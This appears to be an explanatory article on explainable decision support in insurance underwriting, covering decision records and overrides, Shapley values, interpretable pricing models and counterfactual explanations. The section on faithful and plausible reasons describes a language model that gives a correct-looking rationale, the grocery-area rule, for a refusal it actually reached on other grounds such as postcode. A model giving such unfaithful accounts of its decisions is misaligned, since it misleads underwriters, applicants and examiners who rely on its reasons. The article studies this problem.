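# Explainable decision support in insurance underwriting: reasons that can be audited and human overrides that are documented

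## How an underwriting decision is made, recorded and overruled

Insurance underwriting means deciding whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. Insurers have used statistical models for this for decades, and since about 2024 some have added language models, which read application documents and write recommendations in ordinary prose. Such software is decision support if it advises a person who makes the decision, and it is explainable if it also gives reasons that someone can check, such as the facts that mattered, the rule or formula that applied, or the change that would have produced a different answer. Underwriters need those reasons to catch the software's mistakes, applicants need them to contest a refusal, and insurance regulators need them to examine the company afterwards. The reasons help little if the stated reason is not the one that led to the decision,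 or if the person who reviews the advice makes the outcome worse.

### From submission to notice

Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, use a fictional shop, Maple Street Market, to illustrate the test applications they wrote for underwriting software. The shop is applying for a business owner's policy, which packages property and liability cover for a small firm. According to its application, it leases 12,000 square feet and uses the front half for specialty grocery sales and the rest for offices and storage.

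A person or a program must first turn the application into usable data. *Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026) describes a prototype that does this with language models. It cleans up the scanned document, extracts the fields of ACORD 125 (a standard American form for commercial insurance) and queries stand-ins for outside sources, such as flood maps and business credit reports, that contain synthetic data. An insurer may also hold such data itself. Travelers' *Innovation* page, for example, describes a database with details of more than 90 million businesses, nonprofits and municipalities. Singh and Bhowmick estimate that a typical submission takes 40 minutes by hand: 10 for reading, 15 for looking things up, 10 for checking rules and 5 for writing the record. The split is rough, since their own table of manual times adds up to more than an hour.

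The eligibility rules come next. The guidebook that Richardson and colleagues wrote for their experiment accepts specialty grocers only if the grocery portion occupies less than 5,000 square feet. No field on the application gives that figure, so the software has to calculate it. Half of 12,000 square feet is 6,000, which is over the limit, so Maple Street Market fails. In another version of the case, the application omits the floor area, but property data and a public description put the grocery portion at one third of 8,000 square feet, about 2,667, and the shop qualifies if it meets the other conditions. In a third version, no source supplies the figure, and the right answer is to refer the case to a person with authority to decide it.

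Rules also differ in strictness. Singh and Bhowmick use six "hard stops" and four warnings. A wood-frame building of more than three storeys triggers a hard stop, which sends the case to a person however confident the software is. A building more than forty years old without renovation triggers only a warning, which lowers the confidence score and is recorded in the log.

A model may also score the risk. In the same prototype, software rates three aspects of a commercial motor application, and a language model merges the ratings under stated weights of 0.30 for the fleet, 0.45 for the drivers and 0.25 for the operations. Singh and Bhowmick concede that the total is not an auditable arithmetic step, because a language model does the merging. The stated weights therefore do not establish that the drivers accounted for 45 percent of the score an underwriter sees.

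The insurer normally starts from a base rate and adjusts it with rating factors, which are characteristics of the applicant or property that change the premium. In much of American insurance, the resulting price must follow a filed rate, a price or formula that the insurer has submitted to a state regulator. Travelers' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the usual legal standard that rates may not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In Singh and Bhowmick's design, the pricing step cannot run until the application passes the rules, so Maple Street Market would get no price unless a person intervened.

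An underwriter who receives the case can follow the recommendation, change its terms or overrule it. The insurer then sends the applicant an offer or a refusal, called a declination. If the insurer refuses or charges more, the law may require it to give reasons. American and European law define this duty differently.

### Where the tool decides

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a tool that can only make recommendations. One language model drafts a recommendation to bind (put the cover in force), decline or refer, with supporting facts and unresolved issues. A second model looks for flaws in the draft, and the first then revises it. The output format has no field that could put a policy in force, and an underwriter makes every binding decision.

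Richardson and colleagues instead let software accept clear cases and reject clear violations, so a person sees only uncertain cases. The software's decisions are called straight-through decisions, and nobody reviews them. Maple Street Market, with its 6,000 square feet, would receive one. Singh and Bhowmick let software accept an application when its confidence reaches 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they send every hard stop to an underwriter with a recommendation to decline.

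Insurers use software both to make underwriting decisions and to recommend choices to people, sometimes within the same company. According to its annual report, Travelers evaluates small-business risks on an automated platform through which agents can quote, bind and issue a substantial amount of new business, while its own staff help underwrite the more complex cases. Travelers has also described a tool that recommends how to classify a business and leaves the agent to choose the category.

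Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that where to put the line is a policy choice, which depends on the relative harm from wrong acceptances, wrong rejections, unnecessary reviews and delay. The insurer pays for a bad risk it accepted, but a wrong rejection mostly hurts the applicant, who therefore has the stronger interest in having a person review refusals. Automating refusals as readily as acceptances gives that interest little weight.

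### What the record must hold

A decision record is the stored account of one case. It should let someone who was not there, and who may be hostile, reconstruct what happened, perhaps years later. The record below continues the Maple Street Market example with invented details and assumes that an underwriter reviews every recommended refusal.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Maple Street Market; new business owner's policy; application of 14 September 2026 |
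| Inputs and sources | 12,000 sq ft leased (application, premises section); grocery sales in front half (application, operations note); no alcohol sales (application) |
| Versions | Underwriting guidebook 7.2; model 3.1 |
| Recommendation | Decline |
| Rationale | Half of 12,000 sq ft is 6,000 sq ft of grocery space; guidebook limit is below 5,000 |
| Person who decided | J. Ortega, senior underwriter |
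| Action | Override; accepted at the filed rate, 16 September 2026 |
| Reason for override | Applicant's floor plan of 15 September shows a 16-seat café occupying 1,400 sq ft of the front half; grocery space is 4,600 sq ft |
| Notice | Offer of cover, 16 September 2026 |

An override is a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. When giving a reason, Ortega named a document and a fact that the software lacked, so a later reader can ask for the floor plan and redo the subtraction. If Ortega had written only "underwriter's judgment", that reader would have nothing to check. The record also keeps the original recommendation beside the decision that replaced it, because otherwise nobody could tell that an override took place.

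The version numbers matter when a rule changes. If the insurer raises the grocery limit to 7,000 square feet next year, a reviewer who consults the current guidebook won't be able to explain the recommendation to decline. The reviewer can't rely on rerunning the case either. Singh and Bhowmick report that their risk scores vary between runs, partly because their stand-in data sources return random values, and a live data source would also change over time. The record therefore has to preserve the model's original output as well as its inputs.

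The record of an underwriting decision has to preserve the facts behind a summary figure. Singh and Bhowmick follow a courier firm whose main driver had a drink-driving offence in 2021, a reckless-driving offence in 2022 and an at-fault accident in 2023. Software extracts the number 3, and a rule that stops any driver with two or more major violations in three years compares that number with its threshold of 2. Whether all three incidents fall within the three years depends on the date from which one counts, but the rule's code reads only the total, so an underwriter who wanted to question the result would need the dates.

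Richardson and colleagues recommend keeping the data, the guidebook passages the software retrieved, the model's output, the reason for any escalation and any human override. Singh and Bhowmick's software sends the underwriter a package that contains most of this, plus the identifier of the broken rule. A separate log holds the time, inputs and outputs of each data query. Singh and Bhowmick don't list a model version or the underwriter's eventual answer among the package's fields, but Roy and Singh's log does record the human action.

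American rules on insurers' files are older than these tools. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators draft common rules, offers states a template for adoption, the *Market Conduct Record Retention and Production Model Regulation* (2004). It requires insurers to keep, for each policy issued, whatever guidelines, manuals or other information an examiner would need to reconstruct the rating and underwriting, including credit scores and underwriting notes. Insurers must keep these records for the policy term plus three years and store electronic records so that they cannot later be altered. The regulation's wording does not mention models, but an examiner probably could not reconstruct a model-driven price without knowing which model produced it.

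The template requires less for refusals. The file must contain the application, any documentation that substantiates the decision and any notice required by law, and the insurer must keep it for the current year plus three more. The explicit language about reconstruction appears in the provision on issued policies, not in the one on refusals. Insurers need not keep a file on a request for a quotation that never becomes a completed application.

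States have adopted the template with variations. West Virginia has the same list of materials for reconstruction, and the Rhode Island Department of Business Regulation uses the same definition of a declined file. Missouri requires that examiners be able to readily determine an insurer's underwriting practices. Its rule does not oblige insurers to create records that never existed, though the regulator may request them to save examination costs. These provisions are in tension when a tool never stored its reasons.

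In the European Union, the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (EIOPA, 2025), issued by the EU's supervisory authority for insurance and pensions, covers record-keeping, explainability and human oversight, among other subjects. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *EU insurance supervisor guides firms on managing AI risks*, insurers should document training data, testing data and modelling methods well enough for others to reproduce and trace them. This documentation describes how a model was developed, so finding out what the model did with Maple Street Market still requires the record of that case.

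### Who reads the reasons

A rationale is the reasons given for one recommendation or decision, in words or numbers. Linklaters reports that EIOPA expects insurers to adapt explanations to the needs of different recipients, and in underwriting those needs differ considerably.

The underwriter reads the rationale before deciding, often in a hurry, and needs to see where it might be wrong. For Maple Street Market, the underwriter needs to see the subtotal of 6,000 square feet and the sentence it came from, because the error was counting the whole front half as grocery space. The underwriter also needs to know which facts are missing, as much as which are stated.

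The applicant reads the explanation after the decision and usually sees nothing else. If the applicant is a shopkeeper, an explanation written in the language of the underwriting guide is of no use. A plain statement of the decisive fact and its source helps more, because the shopkeeper can then correct an error. It also helps to give some indication of what would have led to a different result.

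The last reader is the examiner, who inspects an insurer's conduct for a state regulator and reads many files together. The examiner wants to know whether the insurer applied the same rule to similar shops, whether the stated version of the rule was in force and whether overrides follow a pattern, so one persuasive rationale proves little. If the insurer writes a separate account for each reader instead of drawing them all from one record, the accounts may diverge, leaving the applicant with a reason that the file does not support.

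### Four kinds of explanation

A transparent formula is its own explanation, because a reader can put in the numbers and recompute the answer. Examples are the grocery limit and a premium that multiplies a base rate by published factors.

Many models are too complicated to interpret directly. Feature attribution explains a single prediction by crediting part of it to each input. Suppose a model gives Maple Street Market a risk score of 62 when the average shop scores 50. The attribution might be 9 points for floor area, 5 for the age of the building and minus 2 for a clean loss history, which add up to the difference of 12. Shapley values, a method borrowed from game theory, are a common way to calculate these amounts.

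A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, the tool would have recommended acceptance if the grocery space had been less than 5,000 square feet. This is useful to an applicant who can alter the premises or correct the figure, but it doesn't show how much the other inputs counted.

Language models mostly produce written reasons that cite documents. In Roy and Singh's design, the model must attach a source document or guideline section to each risk factor. The reader can confirm that a cited guideline section exists and covers the case, but a correct citation does not show that the section influenced the model.

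### Faithful and plausible reasons

The gap between a good citation and a real influence is an example of the difference between plausible and faithful explanations in natural language processing research. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because legal consequences follow.

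The same can happen to a shop. Suppose a model recommends declining Maple Street Market because of its postcode, but gives as its reason that the grocery area exceeds 5,000 square feet. That statement is accurate for the application as submitted and the guidebook supports it, so an underwriter who checks it will find nothing wrong. But if someone changed the grocery area to 4,000 square feet and reran the case, the model would still recommend declining, and might well give some other plausible reason.

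A model can generate the correct reason for a decision that it reached on other grounds, so agreement with the correct reason is no evidence that a rationale is faithful. Richardson and colleagues score their software's rationales by how close they are in meaning to reasons that human reviewers had validated. They caution that closeness does not establish actuarial correctness or legal sufficiency. It also does not establish that the stated reason influenced the decision.

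Hard stops of the kind Singh and Bhowmick use can be explained more reliably because ordinary program code applies them. The rule recorded in the file is the one that stopped the courier firm, and any mistake must lie in that rule or the data it received. There is no such guarantee when language models explain themselves. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their self-explanations are plausible by default, and that training on human feedback may work against faithful ones. Nobody can simply look inside a model and compare its explanation with what it did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers judge faithfulness through indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and that the results can vary with the task and the model.

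### Accepting and rejecting advice

Human review is supposed to catch the software's errors, but underwriters can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's advice when it is wrong, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice. A fluent rationale that doesn't reflect how the tool reached its advice makes automation bias more likely, because it gives the underwriter a reason to stop checking.

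Insurers can easily count the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers overrule. Travelers stated that agents chose its recommended business classification at least 80 percent of the time, which implies an override rate of no more than 20 percent. That figure alone cannot show whether the agents were right. If a tool correctly recommends accepting or declining in 90 cases out of 100, two underwriters who each overrule it ten times can get very different results. One who overrules exactly the ten mistakes makes 100 correct decisions, while one who misses all ten and reverses ten good recommendations makes 80, compared with 90 for the tool alone.

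Roy and Singh name automation bias as a risk of their own design. They recommend structured procedures for overrides and periodic audits that compare acceptance rates with the accuracy of recommendations. Both of these underwriters would pass such an audit, since each accepts 90 percent of recommendations and the recommendations are right 90 percent of the time. To tell them apart, an auditor has to review individual cases, using the reason for each override and an independent assessment of the right answer. That assessment is hard to get for declined applicants, because the insurer never sees the claims they would have made.

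## Explaining a motor premium with rating factors and Shapley values

An underwriter can check the grocery limit in the Maple Street Market case against a single number, but a motor premium combines many numbers, and how far anyone can check it depends on the kind of model that produced it. Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices, have traditionally preferred the generalized linear model (GLM), partly because they can interpret it. *mSHAP* (2021) explains that many actuaries fit two models, one to predict how many claims a policyholder will make and the other to predict the average cost of a claim. Multiplying the two predictions gives the expected cost of the policy.

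### Factors that multiply

A pricing GLM usually works with logarithms. It starts from a constant and adds one term for each characteristic:

ln(premium) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x describes one characteristic of the applicant, for instance 1 for a young driver and 0 for anyone else, and each b is a weight that the actuary estimates from past claims. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, so a weight of 0.47 for young drivers becomes a factor of about 1.6, and the constant becomes a base rate. For an invented applicant with a base rate of €400, the calculation is as follows.

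| Rating factor | Multiply by | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | €400.00 |
| Young driver | 1.6 | €640.00 |
| Powerful car | 1.2 | €768.00 |
| Area | 1.1 | €844.80 |
| No claims | 0.8 | €675.84 |

The table is a faithful explanation because it includes everything that affected the price. An applicant whose car belongs in a lower power class can divide the premium by 1.2 and ask for a premium of €563.20.

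Converting the factors into money is harder because the amount attributed to each factor depends on the order in which they are applied. Applying the youth factor first, to the base rate, adds €240. Removing it from the finished premium lowers the price from €675.84 to €422.40, a difference of €253.44. Both figures are correct. An insurer that gives its reasons as percentages avoids this problem, but one that writes "your age cost you €240" has chosen an order without telling the applicant.

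The table also doesn't explain why the factor for youth is 1.6 rather than 1.3. Each factor depends on which other variables are in the model. Suppose young drivers make 1.6 times as many claims as older drivers with the same claims history, but twice as many overall, because fewer of them have built up a clean history. A GLM that includes claims history would give youth a factor of about 1.6, and one that leaves it out would give about 2. Neither factor measures the effect of youth alone on driving. To judge whether 1.6 is justified, an examiner needs the claims data and the list of variables the actuary considered, neither of which appears in the customer's calculation.

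### When factors interact

The GLM in the example applies the same factor of 1.6 to young drivers whether they drive a small hatchback or a sports car. An actuary can add a term for young drivers of powerful cars, but Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* that actuaries have to engineer each such term by hand.

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with a small table of predictions. In the first version, switching the second input from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 20 in every row, from 100 to 120, 90 to 110 and 70 to 90. In the second version, the last row rises from 70 to 130, so the second input adds 20 or 60 depending on the first, and no sum of separate effects can reproduce the table.

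Boosted trees find such patterns without anyone specifying them. A decision tree splits policies into groups, perhaps first by the driver's age and then by the power of the car, and predicts one value for each group. Boosting adds together many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. In *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025) fitted a boosted model of claim costs to French car insurance data. The model has 200 trees, each up to four splits deep. All of its arithmetic can be inspected, but nobody could use it to tell a customer why a premium is high.

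Suppose a boosted model gives premiums of €400 for an older driver of an ordinary car, €640 for a young driver of an ordinary car, €480 for an older driver of a powerful car and €960 for a young driver of a powerful car. The first three premiums fit the factors of 1.6 for a young driver and 1.2 for a powerful car, but those factors would make the fourth €768. The young driver of the powerful car pays €560 more than the older driver of the ordinary one, and no table of factors now shows how much of that comes from age.

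### Dividing the difference with the Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a sum of money among players who win it together, according to *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for the insurance industry. To apply his method to a model, one treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The resulting explanations are called SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.

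The calculation needs a price for every subset of the inputs. Write v(S) for the model's output when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and the others have values from some reference. With M inputs in all, the amount credited to input j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. In words, one introduces the applicant's characteristics one at a time, notes how much the price changes when j arrives, and averages over all the orders in which they could arrive.

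Two inputs can be added in only two orders. Adding age first raises the price from €400 to €640, an increase of €240. Adding it after the car raises the price from €480 to €960, an increase of €480. Age's share is the average of these increases, €360. The car adds €80 if it comes first and €320 if it comes second, so its share is €200. The two shares add up to the €560 difference between €400 and €960.

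*On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) sets out four conditions that only the Shapley formula satisfies. The shares must add up to the total. An input that never changes the result gets nothing, and two inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares. If two calculations are added together, each input's share of the combined result is the sum of its shares in the two. These conditions govern only how the total is divided among the inputs, so although people sometimes call the result the fair division, it has no bearing on whether it is fair to charge young drivers more.

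Shapley values can also hide something that the applicant would want to know. Youth alone adds €240 to the premium, and a powerful car alone adds €80. The combination adds another €240, which the formula splits equally between the two factors. An applicant who reads "age €360, car €200" can't tell this from the figures, and might reasonably conclude that a powerful car costs everyone about €200 extra, when it costs an older driver only €80.

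The computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that a model with q inputs has 2^q subsets to price. Nine inputs give 512 subsets and thirty give more than a billion, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample. An insurer that can't reproduce the sample may get slightly different reasons when it reruns the case.

### The choice of reference

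The calculation above compared the applicant with an older driver of an ordinary car, but the formula also allows other references. If the reference is a young driver of an ordinary car, who pays €640, the applicant and the reference don't differ in age, so the formula attributes the whole €320 difference in premium to the car. The table adds a third reference.

| Reference | Reference premium | Credited to age | Credited to car |
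|---|---|---|---|
| Older driver, ordinary car | €400 | €360 | €200 |
| Young driver, ordinary car | €640 | €0 | €320 |
| Older driver, powerful car | €480 | €480 | €0 |

All three rows are arithmetically correct explanations of the same €960 from the same model. An insurer could tell this applicant that the main reason was age, that age played no part, or that the car played no part. Rozenfeld describes the choice as one between asking what distinguishes this case from the average prediction and asking what distinguishes it from some representative case. He also warns that an extreme reference value can badly distort the shares.

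In practice, insurers would probably use an average over many customers as the baseline, but the explanation then depends on the mix of customers. In a hypothetical portfolio of 60 percent older drivers of ordinary cars, 10 percent young drivers of ordinary cars, 20 percent older drivers of powerful cars and 10 percent young drivers of powerful cars, the average premium is €496. Relative to that average, the applicant's age adds €312 and the car adds €152. If the insurer then gains many young customers and the four shares become 30, 40, 10 and 20 percent, the average rises to €616, the contribution of age falls to €156 and that of the car rises to €188. The main reason switches from age to car, although the model, the applicant and the premium are unchanged.

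A decision record that stores Shapley values without the reference group is incomplete, because the examiner needs to know which customers were averaged and the applicant needs at least a phrase such as "compared with our average policyholder". A reference group of drivers the same age as the applicant deserves particular suspicion, because age can then never appear as a reason.

### Inputs that move together

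Many inputs in pricing data are correlated, which causes problems for any method that varies them separately. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are young, have no clean claims history and pay €640, while the other half are older, have a clean history and pay €400. If one actuary builds a model that uses only claims history and another builds one that uses only age, each customer's price will be the same under both models.

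A young applicant pays €120 more than the average of €520. The usual way to calculate what each input contributes, called marginal averaging, combines the applicant's age with other customers' claims histories, and the applicant's claims history with other customers' ages. It attributes all €120 to claims history in the first model and all €120 to age in the second. Both results describe their models correctly, but the reason given to the applicant depends on which of two equally accurate models the insurer chose.

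Conditional averaging avoids the imaginary customers. It calculates age's contribution using only real people of the applicant's age, all of whom pay €640. It does the same for claims history, and each input is assigned €60 under either model. The results are more stable, but they attribute €60 to an input that the model does not use. This is wrong as an explanation of what moved the formula, though it might help an examiner looking for a variable that stands in for another.

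Rozenfeld, who works at the American bank Capital One, argues that conditional averaging is fundamentally flawed because it treats a correlation as a cause. He accepts that marginal averaging has a different defect, because it requires the model to price people about whom it has little or no data. Two models that give the same prices wherever there are data can give different prices for these people.

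He tested how much this matters on a public dataset of French motor third-party liability policies, which cover damage to others. The dataset is a standard test case for actuaries. *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights* (2025) uses a version with 610,206 policies for building models and 67,801 for testing them. Together they produced 26,383 claims, or about 7.4 per hundred policy-years. The inputs include the driver's age and a bonus-malus score, the French no-claims scale. Drivers start at 100, and each year without an accident lowers the score by 5 percent until it reaches 50 after thirteen years. In the data, most drivers over 35 have scores near 50, and most aged 18 to 23 have scores near 100.

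Rozenfeld fitted a boosted-tree model to 80 percent of roughly 680,000 policies. From the rest he drew 50 policies for each age from 18 to 80 (3,150 in total) and calculated Shapley values for the logarithm of predicted claim frequency in two ways. The standard method compared each driver with drivers of every age, while the method he calls stratified used only drivers of the same age. He then assigned the differences between age groups to age, reasoning that age affects the bonus-malus score and not the reverse.

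Apart from driver age, which needed that extra step, every input except bonus-malus had nearly the same values under both methods. The stratified values for bonus-malus were higher than the standard ones for older drivers and lower for younger drivers. A 20-year-old's score of 100 is bad compared with a portfolio in which most people have 50, but ordinary for that age. The explanations for age also differed. Between 30 and 40, age contributed to a lower prediction under the standard method but not under the stratified method.

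Rozenfeld prefers the stratified results because they seem more sensible to him. There is no correct division to check them against, and he used one model on one dataset. The stratified method also gives up one of the four conditions, since two inputs that contribute equally can get different shares. Whichever method one prefers, the disagreement affects age and claims record, which are among the most important predictors in this dataset and two of the reasons a motor customer is most likely to hear.

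### Why rankings of reasons differ

Insurers and examiners also use explanations to find out which factors matter across a whole portfolio, where methods can give different results because they measure different things. Richman and colleagues ranked pairs of interacting inputs in the French data by Friedman's H², a common measure of an interaction's size as a share of the pair's whole joint effect, and by how much the model's error fell when they added that pair. The same pairs ranked near the top on both measures, but in a different order.

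H² can mislead by ranking a weaker interaction above a stronger one. Suppose one pair of inputs has separate effects totalling 96 and an interaction of size 4, while another pair has separate effects totalling 1 and an interaction of size 1. H², the interaction's share of the total, is 4/100, or 0.04, for the first pair and 1/2, or 0.5, for the second. The second pair ranks first because its separate effects are so small. In pricing, the interactions that matter often involve strong factors such as age, whose large separate effects lower H².

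Gao and Sun tested the effect of the division in H² on simulated data, where they knew which interactions were real. Across twelve test functions, the top 15 pairs by H² contained on average 48 percent of the true ones. When they dropped the division and ranked the same models' interactions by size alone, the figure was 88 percent. Ranking by size is therefore better for finding large interactions, though an actuary with another purpose could have good reason to use a different ranking.

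Even the better ranking can pick up noise. Gao and Sun train a second model on separate data to check whether the same patterns appear. In the French motor data, the strongest pair in the first model was vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78 percent of its pattern. Vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3 percent of that pair's pattern. An underwriter who learned from the first model that old cars are especially risky in certain regions would be relying on a chance pattern in one sample. Richman and colleagues, using their own network and measure on the same dataset, ranked bonus-malus and brand first.

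Similar problems arise when explaining a prediction for a single customer. Krúpová and colleagues broke down the prediction for one randomly selected policyholder under several models. In a boosted-tree model, the driver's age and years of holding a licence looked less important in ordinary Shapley values than in values that included their interactions with other inputs. An insurer that gives only the top few reasons could therefore leave out an important one just by using its software's default settings. People can also deliberately make misleading explanation plots, so an examiner shouldn't accept an insurer's plots as independent evidence of how its model works. Wu (2024), whose thesis *Situation Awareness-Based Evaluation Framework for Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* tested Shapley explanations on actuaries, says researchers have paid less attention to the quality of explanations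 than to inventing new ones.

### Models built to be read

An insurer can avoid much of this by choosing a model whose structure limits what needs explaining. Generalized additive models (GAMs) keep the GLM's sum of separate terms but let each term follow a curve, so the effect of age can fall through the twenties, level off and rise again in old age. Adding a limited number of two-way terms gives

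ln(prediction) = b₀ + Σ f(xⱼ) + Σ f(xⱼ, xₖ)

where each input and each chosen pair has its own function f. A reader can draw the single terms as curves and the pairs as coloured grids.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Krúpová and colleagues tested, builds these terms from small trees. It sorts each input into bins, then cycles through the inputs, improving each one's curve slightly at a time. Because each tree uses only one input, no hidden interactions can form. A separate procedure then searches for useful pairs of inputs and adds terms for them. The finished curves are step functions, and because of the logarithm, each step corresponds to a multiplying factor. The insurer can therefore print the model as a rating table much like the one for the €675.84 premium.

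For such a model, the argument over Shapley values largely disappears. If the model has no pairwise terms, marginal Shapley values on the logarithmic scale equal the model's own terms when both are measured from the same average. If it has pairwise terms, an extended version of the method recovers each one separately instead of dividing it between its two inputs. Krúpová and colleagues note that this guarantees that the explanation is faithful to the model, not to the causes of accidents.

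The choice of terms is still partly arbitrary, because more than one set gives the same prices. An insurer can write the four premiums from the boosted-tree example as a base of 400, plus 240 for youth, 80 for a powerful car and a further 240 for the combination. It can also start from 960, subtract 480 for an older driver and 320 for an ordinary car, and add back 240 if both apply. Both versions give 400, 480, 640 and 960, but the effect of age is 240 in the first and 480 in the second. The insurer therefore needs to choose a convention and record it.

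Neural networks can have a readable structure too. Richman and colleagues' pairwise interaction network has one unit for each of the nine inputs in the French data and one for each of the 36 pairs of inputs. It takes a weighted sum of the 45 results and applies the exponential function. The network has 4,147 parameters, but no unit takes more than two inputs, so one can plot each unit's contribution. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) proposes the Actuarial Neural Additive Model, which also imposes sparsity (few terms), smoothness (no jagged curves) and monotonicity. Monotonicity lets an insurer ensure, for example, that a worse claims record never lowers the premium.

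Thirty-six pairs are still a lot for an examiner to review. Gao and Sun's replication test kept about 12 of them on the French data, and an additive model with those pairs achieved 90 percent of the improvement that all the pairs would have given.

### What readability costs in accuracy

These studies usually measure accuracy by deviance, where lower is better. When a model expects μ claims on a policy and N occur, the Poisson deviance is 2(μ − N + N ln(N/μ)). A policy with 0.07 expected claims contributes 0.14 if it has no claim and about 3.46 if it has one. Because nobody can foresee most accidents, even a very good model has a high deviance, and differences between models look tiny. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) suggests that a reduction of about 1 percent may still be worth a substantial amount across a large portfolio.

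Krúpová and colleagues compared ten models on French accidental-damage cover from 2012 to 2021. In the revised version of June 2026, six of them had these deviances on policies held back for testing:

| Model | Cost per claim | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.7364 | 0.3339 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.7356 | 0.3337 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.7318 | 0.3336 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.7332 | 0.3338 |
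| GAMboost (another boosting method) | 0.7353 | 0.3303 |
| Neural additive model | 0.7447 | 0.3349 |

The EBM with pairs did slightly better than XGBoost on both measures, so on these data the insurer could choose the readable model over ordinary boosted trees without losing performance. The GLM also did well, using ordinary rating categories made from the bins that the EBM had learned. This suggests a practical approach for an insurer that must file a conventional tariff, though the GLM's deviance was about 0.1 percent worse than that of the EBM without pairs.

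For the number of claims, however, GAMboost was about 1 percent better than the EBM with pairs, although Krúpová and colleagues consider GAMboost harder to interpret because its many trees may interact in complex ways. The neural additive model was readable but came last in both columns. A readable model can be more or less accurate than one that is harder to interpret.

These rankings are fragile. For cost per claim, XGBoost had a lower deviance than the EBM without pairs, but one significance test favoured that EBM and another favoured XGBoost. The models of claim numbers used only a tenth of the available data. Two of the three authors also work for ADDACTIS France, which supplied the data. The safest conclusion is that the EBM and the boosted trees performed about equally well.

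On the public French dataset, Richman and colleagues report deviances in units of one hundredth. A model with the same rate for everyone scored 25.445, a GLM without interactions 24.102 and a GAM 23.956. The average of ten pairwise interaction networks scored 23.667, 1.8 percent better than the GLM. A single network scored 23.740 on average, so part of the gain comes from combining ten models, which leaves a reader with ten sets of curves to inspect. Richman and colleagues also compare other neural networks, but no boosted trees. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) compares the network with a boosted-tree model on the same 67,801 test policies and describes both as strong forecasters.

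Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, doubt that insurers will replace validated, better-performing models just to communicate with policyholders. They also note that Shapley values describe the premium a customer received, not what would lower it. They may be right about insurers' habits, but on the motor data here, better performance is an assumption that an insurer should have to demonstrate on its own portfolio. If a readable model performs within a fraction of a percent of the existing one, an insurer that keeps the existing model gains very little performance and gives up explanations that an examiner can check.

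## Telling a policyholder what would lower the premium

A readable model shows customers how the insurer arrived at a price, but many would rather know how to pay less. *Road testing transparency in car insurance premiums* (2026), a review by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), examined documents that eight Australian car-insurance brands gave to 320 customers. None of the quotes or renewal notices explained the main factors behind the premium. Supplementary guides listed factors such as where the customer kept the car, but usually did not explain what would reduce the price.

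Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) ask how an insurer should explain an individual premium so that the policyholder can act on the explanation and rely on it. They say a recommended change must lower the model's prediction to a target (validity), alter only what the policyholder can control (actionability), and make the actual outcome likely to meet the target too (reliability). Existing methods can meet the first two conditions, so the paper's main contribution concerns the third.

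### Searching for the smallest change

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations as a way for companies to give reasons without revealing how their models work. The EU's Court of Justice has since considered this approach.

To find such an explanation, a program holds the model fixed and varies one person's data. Fernandes Machado and Huang write the search for insurance as

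minimise over x′:  ℓ(h(x′), Y′) + C · θ(x′, x)

Here x is the customer's actual data, x′ is an altered version and h is the model. Y′ is the range from zero to the target. The term ℓ is zero if the prediction falls within that range and otherwise equals the amount by which it misses. The term θ measures the distance between x and x′, and C sets the weight on that distance. Because the formula adds the two penalties, minimizing it can leave the prediction above the target. Wachter and colleagues therefore increase the weight on the target until the prediction is close enough.

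Suppose the young driver of a powerful car, who pays €960, wants a premium of €700 or less. The driver can't change their age, but switching to an ordinary car would lower the premium to €640, a saving of €320. The Shapley calculation attributed only €200 to the car because it split the extra cost of the combination between car and age. An attribution divides up the existing price rather than measuring what a change would save, so a customer who took the €200 as the available saving would underestimate it by €120.

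The gap between a feature's Shapley contribution and the effect of changing it can be wider in real data. Fernandes Machado and Huang describe a Florida homeowner with a predicted flood loss of 40 percent of the insured value. Four of the ten largest Shapley contributions to that prediction came from features the owner could change, and together they totaled about minus 0.2 percentage points. Changes to those features lowered the prediction to between 17 and 34 percent, although their contributions suggested there was almost nothing to gain.

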